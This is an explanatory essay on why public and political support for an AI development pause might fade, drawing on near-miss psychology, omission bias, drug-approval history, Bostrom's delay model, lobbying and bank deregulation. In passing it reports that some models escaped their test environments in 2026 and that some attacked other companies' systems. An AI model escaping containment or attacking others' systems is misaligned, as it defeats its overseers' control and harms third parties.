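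In 1974 a medical report linked the whooping cough vaccine to brain damage in a small number of children, and newspapers and television covered it heavily. Vaccination fell to about 60 per cent in 1975 and 30 per cent in 1978. Doctors reported more than 65,000 cases of whooping cough in 1978, and 12 people died. Vaccination did not pass 90 per cent until the early 1990s.

A safety scare set off this decline, so the rarity of the disease cannot explain all of it, but rarity made the scare more powerful. Parents were comparing an injury they had seen on television with an illness few of them had ever seen. Voters during a pause might similarly compare a delayed cancer drug with a catastrophe that never came. Some parents may also have reasoned correctly that their own child was fairly safe while most other children were vaccinated, which is closer to Rose's paradox than to misjudging the disease.

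The epidemics showed that the vaccine had been holding the disease back, and doctors and parents could resume vaccination. A country that lifted an AI pause by mistake might get a similar warning from a limited accident. But if the first clear evidence was a global catastrophe, it would come too late to act on.

### Near misses

A limited accident or near-accident might therefore be the best warning available during a pause, but people do not always treat such events as warnings. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, have spent years examining near misses, in which a disaster could well have happened but by chance did not.

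In one experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions, depending on the version they read, had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly higher in both cases than after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss were more willing to choose a risky option. If voters judge in the same way, a government that let a reckless AI project go ahead and avoided disaster by luck would get about as much credit as one that had been careful.

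The same pattern appeared in people's decisions about hurricanes and floods. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, presented members of the public and professional risk experts with decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. As Newswise reported, participants who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less insurance than the others, and some bought none. Those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate when another threatened. They had information that the risk was high, and even the experts were affected.

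The effect depends on how people interpret the escape. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and made people more likely to protect themselves. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of real expertise.

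In *Close encounters*, an article for a general audience, Dillon distinguishes resilient near misses from vulnerable ones. Suppose a storm turns away from a town at the last moment. A resident who remembers an intact house (a resilient near miss) may conclude that the town can cope with storms. One who remembers a tree landing on the empty car next door (a vulnerable near miss) can picture what could have happened to a person. Dillon thinks the memory changes how dangerous the next storm feels, not how likely people think it is. In the 2008 experiments too, people with near-miss information felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure.

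During a pause, people could give a pollster the same probability of catastrophe as before and still feel much safer. Repeating that probability to them would not help much, because they already believe it. *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) emphasizes how people interpret what happened, which a warning can try to influence by describing the harm that nearly occurred. But Dillon compares people who had heard about a vulnerable near miss with people who had heard about a resilient one, so a frightening description may do little more than cancel the false reassurance.

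Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a danger, and the evidence from real life is less consistent. When Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina in 1996, people evacuated, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study by Dow and Cutter, who found that this needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Drivers seem to become more careful after a near miss. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion* (Shum and Xin, 2022) used data from a mobile phone app to show that drivers cut their use of highways by 43 per cent after a near-miss accident, and estimated that their aversion to risk rose by between 11 and 44 per cent. Perhaps people find a near miss less reassuring when they have just had to brake to avoid a crash.

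Most people will hear about an AI incident from a company, an official or a journalist, who has to choose how to describe it. If a model gets out of its test environment, as some did in 2026, and engineers shut it down within hours, the company can say that its safeguards worked and critics can say that everyone was lucky. The company may be right, and if its safeguards would also stop the next model, the incident is a reason for some confidence. Similarly, a world with a working pause may well be safe, but it is a mistake to expect that safety to continue after the pause ends.

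### Whether a pause can come too early

Bostrom lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that the pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they are then less willing to pause when it would do some good. Another is that governments ignore calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warning lose credibility.

The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt went unheeded. Companies kept training larger models, and there was no catastrophe. Since there was no pause, the lack of a catastrophe is evidence about the danger, but only for the models that existed at the time. A person who concluded that later models would also be harmless would be assuming that what was true of weak systems will be true of strong ones, which is a different mistake from the one in the preparedness paradox.

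An early pause would invite both mistakes at once. The models of the day might have been safe, and the pause would keep everyone from finding out whether the next ones were. The pause might also achieve little. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the systems that worry them, rather than weaker predecessors. Partly for this reason, and partly because people die of disease while they wait, he often favours moving quickly towards the most advanced systems and then pausing briefly before using them widely. He gives no evidence that an early pause would make people less willing to pause again, so his warning is best read as a plausible risk.

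One reply is that the warning fitted 2023 better than it fits 2026. In 2023, a six-month pause would have given researchers fairly weak models to study, and the public had seen little to fear. By 2026, models could do days of skilled work on their own, and some had attacked other companies' systems. Researchers would now have more to find during a pause, and voters could say what it was for. A pause is therefore less likely to seem pointless at first, but after several quiet years people could still conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

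Another reply is that pausing once makes it easier to pause again. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, endorses Katja Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible and adds that waiting until AI reaches human level would make pausing harder. On this view, an early pause does not use up the willingness to pause later. A first pause would leave behind inspectors, agreed definitions and ways of tracking chips. It would also show that governments can stop AI development. Many people now doubt this, and some may withhold support only because they think a pause is impossible.

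In response to COVID-19, governments took drastic measures for the first time and might have to do so again. The two sides draw opposite lessons from this. Sceptics think these measures left many people less willing to accept restrictions. Opposition that was scattered in 2020 had years to organise, and some of it changed the law. Kaiser Health News reported that by September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health authorities.

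Supporters of the reply point out that governments and companies learned during the pandemic how to develop a vaccine in under a year and produce hundreds of millions of doses. The next dangerous virus may also be visibly worse than COVID-19, and people might then accept measures they came to resent last time. But governments can abandon this capacity. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with the mRNA technology that had worked so quickly in 2020.

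South Korea's experience better supports the idea that practice helps. MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government's response drew heavy criticism. The country then gave its health authorities wider powers to trace contacts and approve new tests quickly, and they used both within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. But South Koreans had seen people die, so few could have thought the danger was imaginary. A successful AI pause would also leave powers and procedures in place, which might make a second pause easier to run. But there would be no deaths to show that the danger was real, so the second pause might be harder to justify.

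Lockdowns may also be a poor guide to how people would react to an AI pause. They closed schools and kept families apart, while a limit on training new models would leave most people's daily lives unchanged, so opponents should have less anger to organise. But most people would also have no memory of taking part, because the pause would be experienced mainly by the officials and engineers who ran it.

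## When people notice the benefits a pause gives up

Most of the benefits a pause gives up are hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients whom an uninvented drug would have saved. By contrast, when a ban covers something people already have, such as a type of car, the owners know what they have lost and can complain. Forgone benefits can turn people against a pause only if something brings those benefits to their attention.

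### Forgetting the alternative

The opportunity cost of a choice is what a person gives up by making it. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, tested whether shoppers think about it unprompted. They asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was described as not buying it, 75 per cent said they would, compared with 55 per cent when it was described as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The second description added no new information, since money not spent on a DVD is always available for something else.

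Another 196 people could choose a $399 iPod, a $299 one with half the storage, or neither. Among those who chose an iPod, the share who picked the cheaper one rose from 37 to 73 per cent when its description included a reminder that it would leave them $100 in cash. The effect also appeared with real money, when students who had just earned $10 had to buy one of two mugs. A similar reminder raised the share who chose the $3.99 mug over the $10 one from 40 to 60 per cent.

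The effect depended on the wording. When business students chose between stereos at $700 and $1,000, 59 per cent took the cheaper one. That share rose to 82 per cent when students read that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300. When they instead read "spend $300 more" in the description of the more expensive stereo, 51 per cent took the cheaper one, which was not significantly different from 59. An estimate that a pause costs 1 per cent of national income may be closer to the "spend $300 more" wording, because it states the extra cost rather than the money left over.

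Later experiments have found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments, including those from 2009, with 14,005 observations in total. The average effect would raise the share of people making a choice from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent. Without the 2009 experiments, whose effects were unusually large, the share would rise to about 57 per cent.

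Government decisions are a closer parallel to a pause than shopping is. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked 957 people, a mix of members of the Swedish public and experts on setting health care priorities, to act as policy makers. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a health programme when reminded that the money could pay for other health programmes. According to SNS's research brief *The psychology of opportunity costs*, the reminder affected both groups.

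This neglect should help a pause survive. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a law article, argues that voters demand more spending and regulation when they overlook what government programmes require them to give up. Opponents of a pause would have to keep reminding people of the alternative. If their reminders worked as well as the one in the Swedish experiment, support of 55 per cent would fall to between 45 and 49 per cent. The drop would probably be smaller, because participants in the experiment saw the reminder just as they were deciding and heard nobody argue back.

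### Harm from acting and harm from failing to act

People who notice a forgone benefit may still mind losing it less than they would mind an equal harm that somebody caused. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. They then asked how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 people would accept and still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to nine.

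Most people's answers were well below nine, according to Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994). Those who showed this reluctance would accept about five on average, and some would accept none. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from a failure to act. Baron and Ritov see the same distinction in the law, which held drug companies liable for injuries from well-made compulsory vaccines but not for failing to produce a vaccine. Similarly, a company that released a catastrophic AI model would get more blame than a regulator whose caution had delayed a cure.

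But imposing a pause is also an action, so omission bias could make people reluctant to start one. Once a pause is in place, lifting it becomes the action, and the same bias would make people inclined to keep it. Baron and Ritov also found a separate preference for the status quo, which would have the same effect in both cases. On this evidence, forgone benefits should be a more persuasive argument against a new pause than against an established one.

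Omission bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A 2022 review, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found a moderate average effect, which was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions. Connolly and Reb objected that the question used in the vaccine experiments forces people into complicated trade-offs. When they asked a simpler one, 60 per cent of people rated symptoms of the disease and side effects of the vaccine as equally serious. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, found no difference between disease symptoms and vaccine side effects in how serious 202 women thought they were or how well the women remembered them. The researchers add, however, that people who show the bias in hypothetical vaccine decisions are less likely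 to vaccinate in real life.

### What brings a loss into view

A forgone benefit is easier to notice when people can compare their own country with one that has no restriction, when a particular patient needs the missing treatment, or when a price rises, as petrol prices did before Americans called for more offshore drilling. It is also easier to notice when people have seen a product that they then cannot have. That could feel like losing something they own, and people usually want more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it.

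Psychologists long thought that a single, identified patient would be especially persuasive. In 1987 Americans gave more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for hungry children. People who read about one little girl and saw her picture gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics gave $1.17. Explaining this difference to people beforehand reduced gifts to the girl to $1.36 and barely changed gifts from those who read statistics.

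People may care more about a specific person even when they don't know that person's name or face. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked for donations to build a house for a needy family. People gave more when the letter said the charity had already selected the family than when it said the charity would select one later, though neither letter identified the family. People might similarly care more about patients who are already ill than about those who will fall ill in ten years.

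Larger studies have since cast doubt on the effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the appeal for the little girl included a picture, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, while the statistical appeal had none of these. In two experiments with about 2,000 people in total, they found no difference between appeals for one person and appeals for many. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed 2024 attempt to reproduce the charity result. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, tested 2,003 participants and also failed to reproduce a related finding.

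For public policy, the effect may even be reversed. Hart and colleagues cite Iyengar's finding that Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. A campaign advertisement about one sick child might therefore do little to turn voters against a pause.

All of these experiments measured how onlookers reacted. Patients who know that a restriction is keeping a treatment from them can also act on their own behalf, and in the United States they once did so very effectively.

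### Drug approval in the United States

In 1961 doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative on sale in dozens of countries, was causing severe birth defects. Thousands of children were affected, but few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to allow the drug onto the market without better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress passed a stricter law that required companies to show in proper trials that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas previously they could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time.

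The comparison with other countries initially favoured caution. Americans could look at Europe and see the children whom their own regulator had spared.

The drawbacks of the 1962 law took longer to come to light. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year after it. He used data from before the law to predict how many drugs would have appeared without it, and attributed most of the fall to the law. After allowing for the bad drugs the law had kept off the market, he estimated that it hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases would have. Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had also fallen abroad, and that many of the missing drugs might have been useless.

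William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain instead. Many new drugs reached Britain years earlier, and the American delay became known as the "drug lag". British doctors, for example, were treating high blood pressure with propranolol well before the FDA approved it for that purpose in 1976. Wardell could name particular medicines, which Peltzman could not do for his missing drugs. But Britain had also accepted practolol, a similar heart drug that damaged some patients' eyes and was withdrawn from general sale in the mid-1970s.

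Economists and drug companies complained about the lag for years, but approval remained slow. By the late 1980s AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, many of them young. People with AIDS often knew which experimental drugs companies were testing, and knew that they might die before the trials ended. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters organised by ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists, surrounded the FDA's headquarters. Some carried cardboard gravestones on which they blamed the agency. The artist David Wojnarowicz wore a jacket on which he asked people to drop his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS.

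Besides making the deaths visible, the activists studied pharmacology and trial design and brought detailed proposals to officials. The FDA let patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs, and later let some take experimental drugs outside trials. In 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a blood test result, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company has to confirm the benefit afterwards. In the same year Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

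The activists were only part of the cause. The Reagan administration already wanted lighter regulation, and the FDA had begun to widen access to experimental drugs in 1987, before the protest. The 1962 law also stayed in place, so companies still have to show that their drugs work. But people who could name the drugs they were waiting for helped achieve in a few years what more than a decade of complaints about the law's effect on the average consumer had not.

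Critics of faster approval reply that early signs that a drug works can mislead. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, for people who had HIV but no symptoms, but a large European trial called Concorde later found that starting it early did not help them live longer. The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew it for that use in 2011, because further trials had not shown that it helped women live longer or better. Some of the trials meant to confirm a drug's benefits finish years late. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Some AIDS activists came to share these worries. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, whose founders had come from ACT UP, angered other activists by asking the FDA to require a larger trial before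 approving a promising drug called saquinavir.

### How benefits make a technology seem safer

Noticing a technology's benefits can also change how dangerous people think it is. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that the more useful people judged a technology to be, the less risky they tended to judge it. This is odd, because usefulness is no guide to safety, and people have most reason to tolerate a dangerous technology when it is very useful. Alhakami and Slovic found that the pattern depended on whether people felt favourably towards the technology overall. People seemed to use this feeling to judge both its risk and its benefit, a shortcut psychologists now call the affect heuristic.

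Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the idea in 2000. In one experiment, students who had to answer quickly showed the pattern more strongly. In another, students read texts that described only the benefits or only the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Students who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although the text had not mentioned risk.

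Emir Efendić and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in two larger studies in 2021, but people who read that a technology had small benefits did not come to think it riskier. If people respond to AI the same way, opponents of a pause could make them less afraid just by talking about cures, while supporters could not make them more afraid by dismissing the cures as hype.

The affect heuristic could therefore link the two causes of fading support. Someone who starts to resent the loss of new medicines may come to think AI is safer without learning anything about its safety. Conversely, a frightening incident might make the lost medicines seem less valuable. But these experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read a short text. During a long pause, people would hear about both benefits and risks many times, and whichever they heard about last might influence them most.

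### What an AI pause would take away

People could keep using existing models during a pause, so they would lose only future ones, which they have never tried. They would also be slow to notice missing medicines. Bostrom notes that many medical advances have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. A pause that began in 2027 might not reduce the supply of new drugs until the 2030s.

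Lost economic growth is hard to notice for a similar reason. People compare their income with last year's, not with what it would have been without a pause. They would notice the loss more if AI had already sped up growth and the pause brought it back down.

People would most easily notice what a pause gives up if it blocked a finished model just before release. The company could publish the model's test results, and customers could see what they were missing. If the pause stopped development before training started, there would be no results to publish. Limits on chips might also raise the price of using existing models, which people would notice at once.

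Foreign models could show people what they were giving up under a pause, much as British drugs showed Wardell what American patients were missing. If a country outside the pause released a better model, people inside could read about what it did, and if the developer let anyone download it, they could run it themselves. If every country capable of training such a model joined the pause, there would be no foreign model to compare against, so a more complete pause would make the lost benefits harder to see. A foreign model that caused an accident would strengthen the case for the pause, as thalidomide did for the FDA.

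An AI pause would have no obvious equivalent of the AIDS protesters, who could name the drugs they wanted. A person with motor neurone disease today cannot know whether the next model would have helped to cure it. But promises by company leaders give patients something more specific to expect. Amodei, for example, predicts cures within five to ten years. If a pause began and ten years passed without those cures, patients could blame the pause, even if the prediction was never realistic.

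Amodei, who wants a slowdown, thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that progress would "still seem fast". If he is right, the lost benefits would be modest. But campaigners against a pause could quote his promises about AI's benefits and leave out his case for slowing down.

### Counting the lives lost to delay

Bostrom tries to put a number on the cost of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing the operation is not safe either. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, might conquer ageing if it worked as intended. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than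 never, would raise average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Governments could also launch later, so Bostrom builds a second model in which safety work reduces the danger while people wait. The more dangerous the system is at the start, the more a year of this work reduces the risk. But one person in forty dies each year, and loses whatever chance they had of surviving the launch and living for centuries. The table shows the model's results if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

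| Risk of catastrophe at the start | Risk removed by a year's work | Share of people who die that year but would have survived a launch | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 2.4% | Immediately |
| 20% | 2 points | 2% | After 8.1 months |
| 50% | 5 points | 1.25% | After 9.4 years |

If the risk that everyone dies starts at 20 per cent, the gain from waiting a year almost equals the loss, so it is worth waiting only a few months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the gain is four times the loss. In both cases, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk has fallen to a little under 19 per cent.

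The answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before it, the wait at 20 per cent risk grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the wait falls to zero.

The assumed death rate matters more. A rate of one in forty gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly three-quarters of 1 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, if the risk is 20 per cent, waiting a year means that 0.6 per cent of people lose their chance of a long life, while the risk falls by two percentage points. By the same reasoning, the best wait would then be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

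In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He points out that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, leaves future generations for later work, and says his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy. Häggström does not think this excuses him, because policymakers may take the results literally anyway.

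Häggström also argues that the calculation leaves out what people want. He thinks that most ordinary people, if offered a life of a thousand years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse, would find the offer absurd. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, and Bostrom accepts that people's stated preferences may differ from what would benefit them. But public support for a pause depends on what people want, even if a calculation shows that they would gain by lifting it.

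Finally, Häggström says that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with AIDS drugs is weakest here, because a dying patient who took an untested drug was mainly risking their own life, whereas a person who demanded an early launch would be risking everyone's.

Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early AI launch because they are least able to wait, so a movement against a pause might draw many members from these groups. He adds that an old person might still prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

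## How fading concern becomes a decision to lift restrictions

Even if people become less afraid or miss what they gave up, officials must still end the pause or let it lapse. They are more likely to do so if voters give them no credit for keeping it and most of those still lobbying them are people the pause hurts.

### How voters treat prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for natural disasters or only for helping afterwards. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and hurricane planning. They compared each county with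 itself over time, allowing for national swings, to estimate how spending in the three years before an election affected the vote.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

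Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage over one four-year election cycle by about $49 million, roughly $7 for every dollar. Flood defences last longer than four years, and counting later savings raised the estimate to about $15 for every dollar, after allowing for wear and for what the money could have earned elsewhere. This is an average for projects the government funded, and the best project it rejected would probably have saved less. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

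Healy and Malhotra examined why voters do not reward spending on disaster preparedness. The best-supported explanation was that people reward money they receive personally. Relief paid to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Preparedness money rarely goes to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward it if it did. There was less support for the idea that voters fail to credit a president for projects that pay off under a successor, since projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either. There was also less support for the idea that voters notice only large projects, since those did no better.

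A pause would protect everyone without giving anyone money, so on this evidence a politician who defends one should expect little credit from voters if no catastrophe happens. But a pause would be widely known, whereas most voters have never heard of their county's flood-planning grant. People who favoured a pause could reward a politician for supporting it even without seeing results, as long as they still cared enough to vote on the issue.

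Politicians' fear of being blamed for a catastrophe might protect a pause better than their hope of credit for preventing one. Healy and Malhotra detected no loss of votes for the president's party from natural disaster damage alone, which is not encouraging. But political decisions don't cause hurricanes, and if a catastrophe followed a vote to lift limits on AI, people would know whom to blame.

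### Why the losers keep fighting

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a pause costs one company $10 billion a year and provides safety worth $100 a year to each of 300 million people. The public gains three times as much as the company loses. But someone who spends a weekend campaigning for the pause will hardly affect the outcome, and gets the $100 of safety anyway if other people do the work. The company could hire a hundred lobbyists and recover their fees many times over if they weakened the law even slightly.

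Olson's argument alone suggests that laws that help many people at the expense of a few should hardly ever pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to explain why they sometimes do. He sorted policies by whether many people or few benefit, and whether many or few bear the burden. When many benefit and a few bear the burden, he thought, passing the law takes a political entrepreneur, someone who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse a public that would otherwise stay out of it. Ralph Nader did this for car safety with a 1965 book attacking the manufacturers, and Congress passed a safety law the next year.

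The public then turns to other things, but the industry still has to deal with the regulator every week. Fading attention therefore strengthens the opponents of a restriction even if they persuade nobody new.

### What the AI industry has at stake

The companies that would oppose a pause have invested heavily in AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

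They have promised to spend far more in the years ahead. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's figures, puts the combined commitments of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, some unrelated to data centres. Meta alone has committed more than $800 billion. Nearly half of that is for data-centre leases that have not started, with payments spread over up to 30 years.

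Meta would still owe the rent during a pause. Its data centres could earn money by running existing models, so a pause would not wipe out the whole investment, but companies presumably signed many of these contracts expecting better models and fast-growing demand. Their shareholders would lose too, including millions of people who own the shares through a pension fund, so Olson's picture of a few losers facing a large public is too simple for AI.

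A slowdown could strengthen the largest AI developers just as others are trying to catch up, according to critics cited in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that it could also ease their finances, because they have to pay for each new round of research while building capacity to serve customers. Hsiao adds that no public evidence shows this was why they called for a slowdown. A leading company might well defend a pause that protected its lead. But under a cap on compute, rivals could gradually reach the same limit, which would give the leader less reason to want the cap.

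### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies' executives and investors have already tried to influence who makes the rules. Much of their money goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend roughly that much on capital projects in an hour. Those four are not the main donors, but the comparison suggests the industry could afford to spend far more.

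The money came from both sides of the argument. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also large donors. Public First wants stricter rules and gets substantial support from Anthropic.

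Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. But Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected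 data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Money alone did not win these contests for the industry. Voters knew about data centres and were hostile to them, and supporters of regulation had a rich sponsor. Neither condition is certain to last through a pause. Anthropic, for example, might become less willing to fund supporters of regulation after several years of restrictions on its own business. A lobbyist seeking an exemption would also not have to win an election.

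### How a long calm weakens regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, the economist Joshua Aizenman set out a model of why governments regulate banks too little in good times. People in the model do not know how likely a crisis is and learn from experience. Each calm year lowers their estimate, so they choose weaker regulation. In an article for general readers, Aizenman wrote that "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services". He also noted that nobody can identify the people an avoided crisis would have hurt, while the cost of the rules is visible.

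A simplified version, which does not use Aizenman's own equations, shows the mechanism. Let r be the strictness of the rules, from 0 for no rules to 1 for rules that prevent every crisis. The public chooses the r that makes this yearly total as small as possible:

p × L × (1 − r) + ½ × c × r²

The first part is the loss people expect from crises, where p is the yearly chance of a crisis they would expect without rules and L is the damage a crisis would do. The second part is the burden of the rules, which rises faster as they get stricter, and c sets how heavy that burden is. The total is smallest when r = pL / c, or when r = 1 if pL / c is more than 1.

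Suppose L is 40 and c is 4. People who think p is 10 per cent choose r = 1, the strictest rules. If a long calm lowers their estimate to 5 per cent, they choose r = 0.5. They think this leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of a crisis each year (0.05 × 0.5), but if p is actually still 10 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent.

The lower estimate is justified if banks stayed safe under loose rules. If strict rules kept them safe, it is the preparedness paradox again.

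### American bank rules from 2010 to 2023

American bank regulation after 2008 fits Aizenman's account fairly well. In 2010, when 157 banks failed, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter rules, including regular tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. In 2018, when no banks failed, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed many of those rules the following year.

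Calm was only part of the reason Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018. President Trump had promised to dismantle the act, and banks had lobbied for years. Greg Becker, who ran Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators in 2015 to raise the asset threshold for stricter regulation. But the change of government doesn't fully explain the 2018 law, because 17 members of the Senate Democratic caucus also voted for it. The law left most of Dodd-Frank in force.

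In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, collapsed after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic failed in May. All three had assets between the old and new thresholds.

People still dispute how much the loosening contributed. A Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, its head of bank supervision, concluded that weaker rules and less assertive supervision had made it harder to deal with Silicon Valley Bank's problems. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had about 17 per cent fewer easily sold assets than required in February 2023, which might have forced it to act sooner. The review also blamed the bank's managers, and supervisors who had found problems but hadn't made the bank fix them.

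Sceptics point out that the Federal Reserve's main stress tests had modelled a recession with falling interest rates, while Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble because rates rose, so more frequent tests of the same kind might have missed the danger. Barney Frank, one of the two politicians Dodd-Frank is named after, denied that the 2018 law had contributed to Signature's failure, but he was not neutral, having joined Signature's board and supported a higher threshold. The liquidity shortfall is the best evidence that the loosening mattered at Silicon Valley Bank, but it does not show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

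The failures did not produce the strong reaction one would expect from Aizenman's model. Regulators proposed much higher capital requirements for large banks in July 2023. The banks campaigned fiercely against the proposal, and in September 2024 Barr announced a plan to cut the increase by about half. Perhaps the scare was too mild. The government had protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, so few voters lost money. A limited AI accident after the end of a pause might be just as hard to interpret and as easy to forget.

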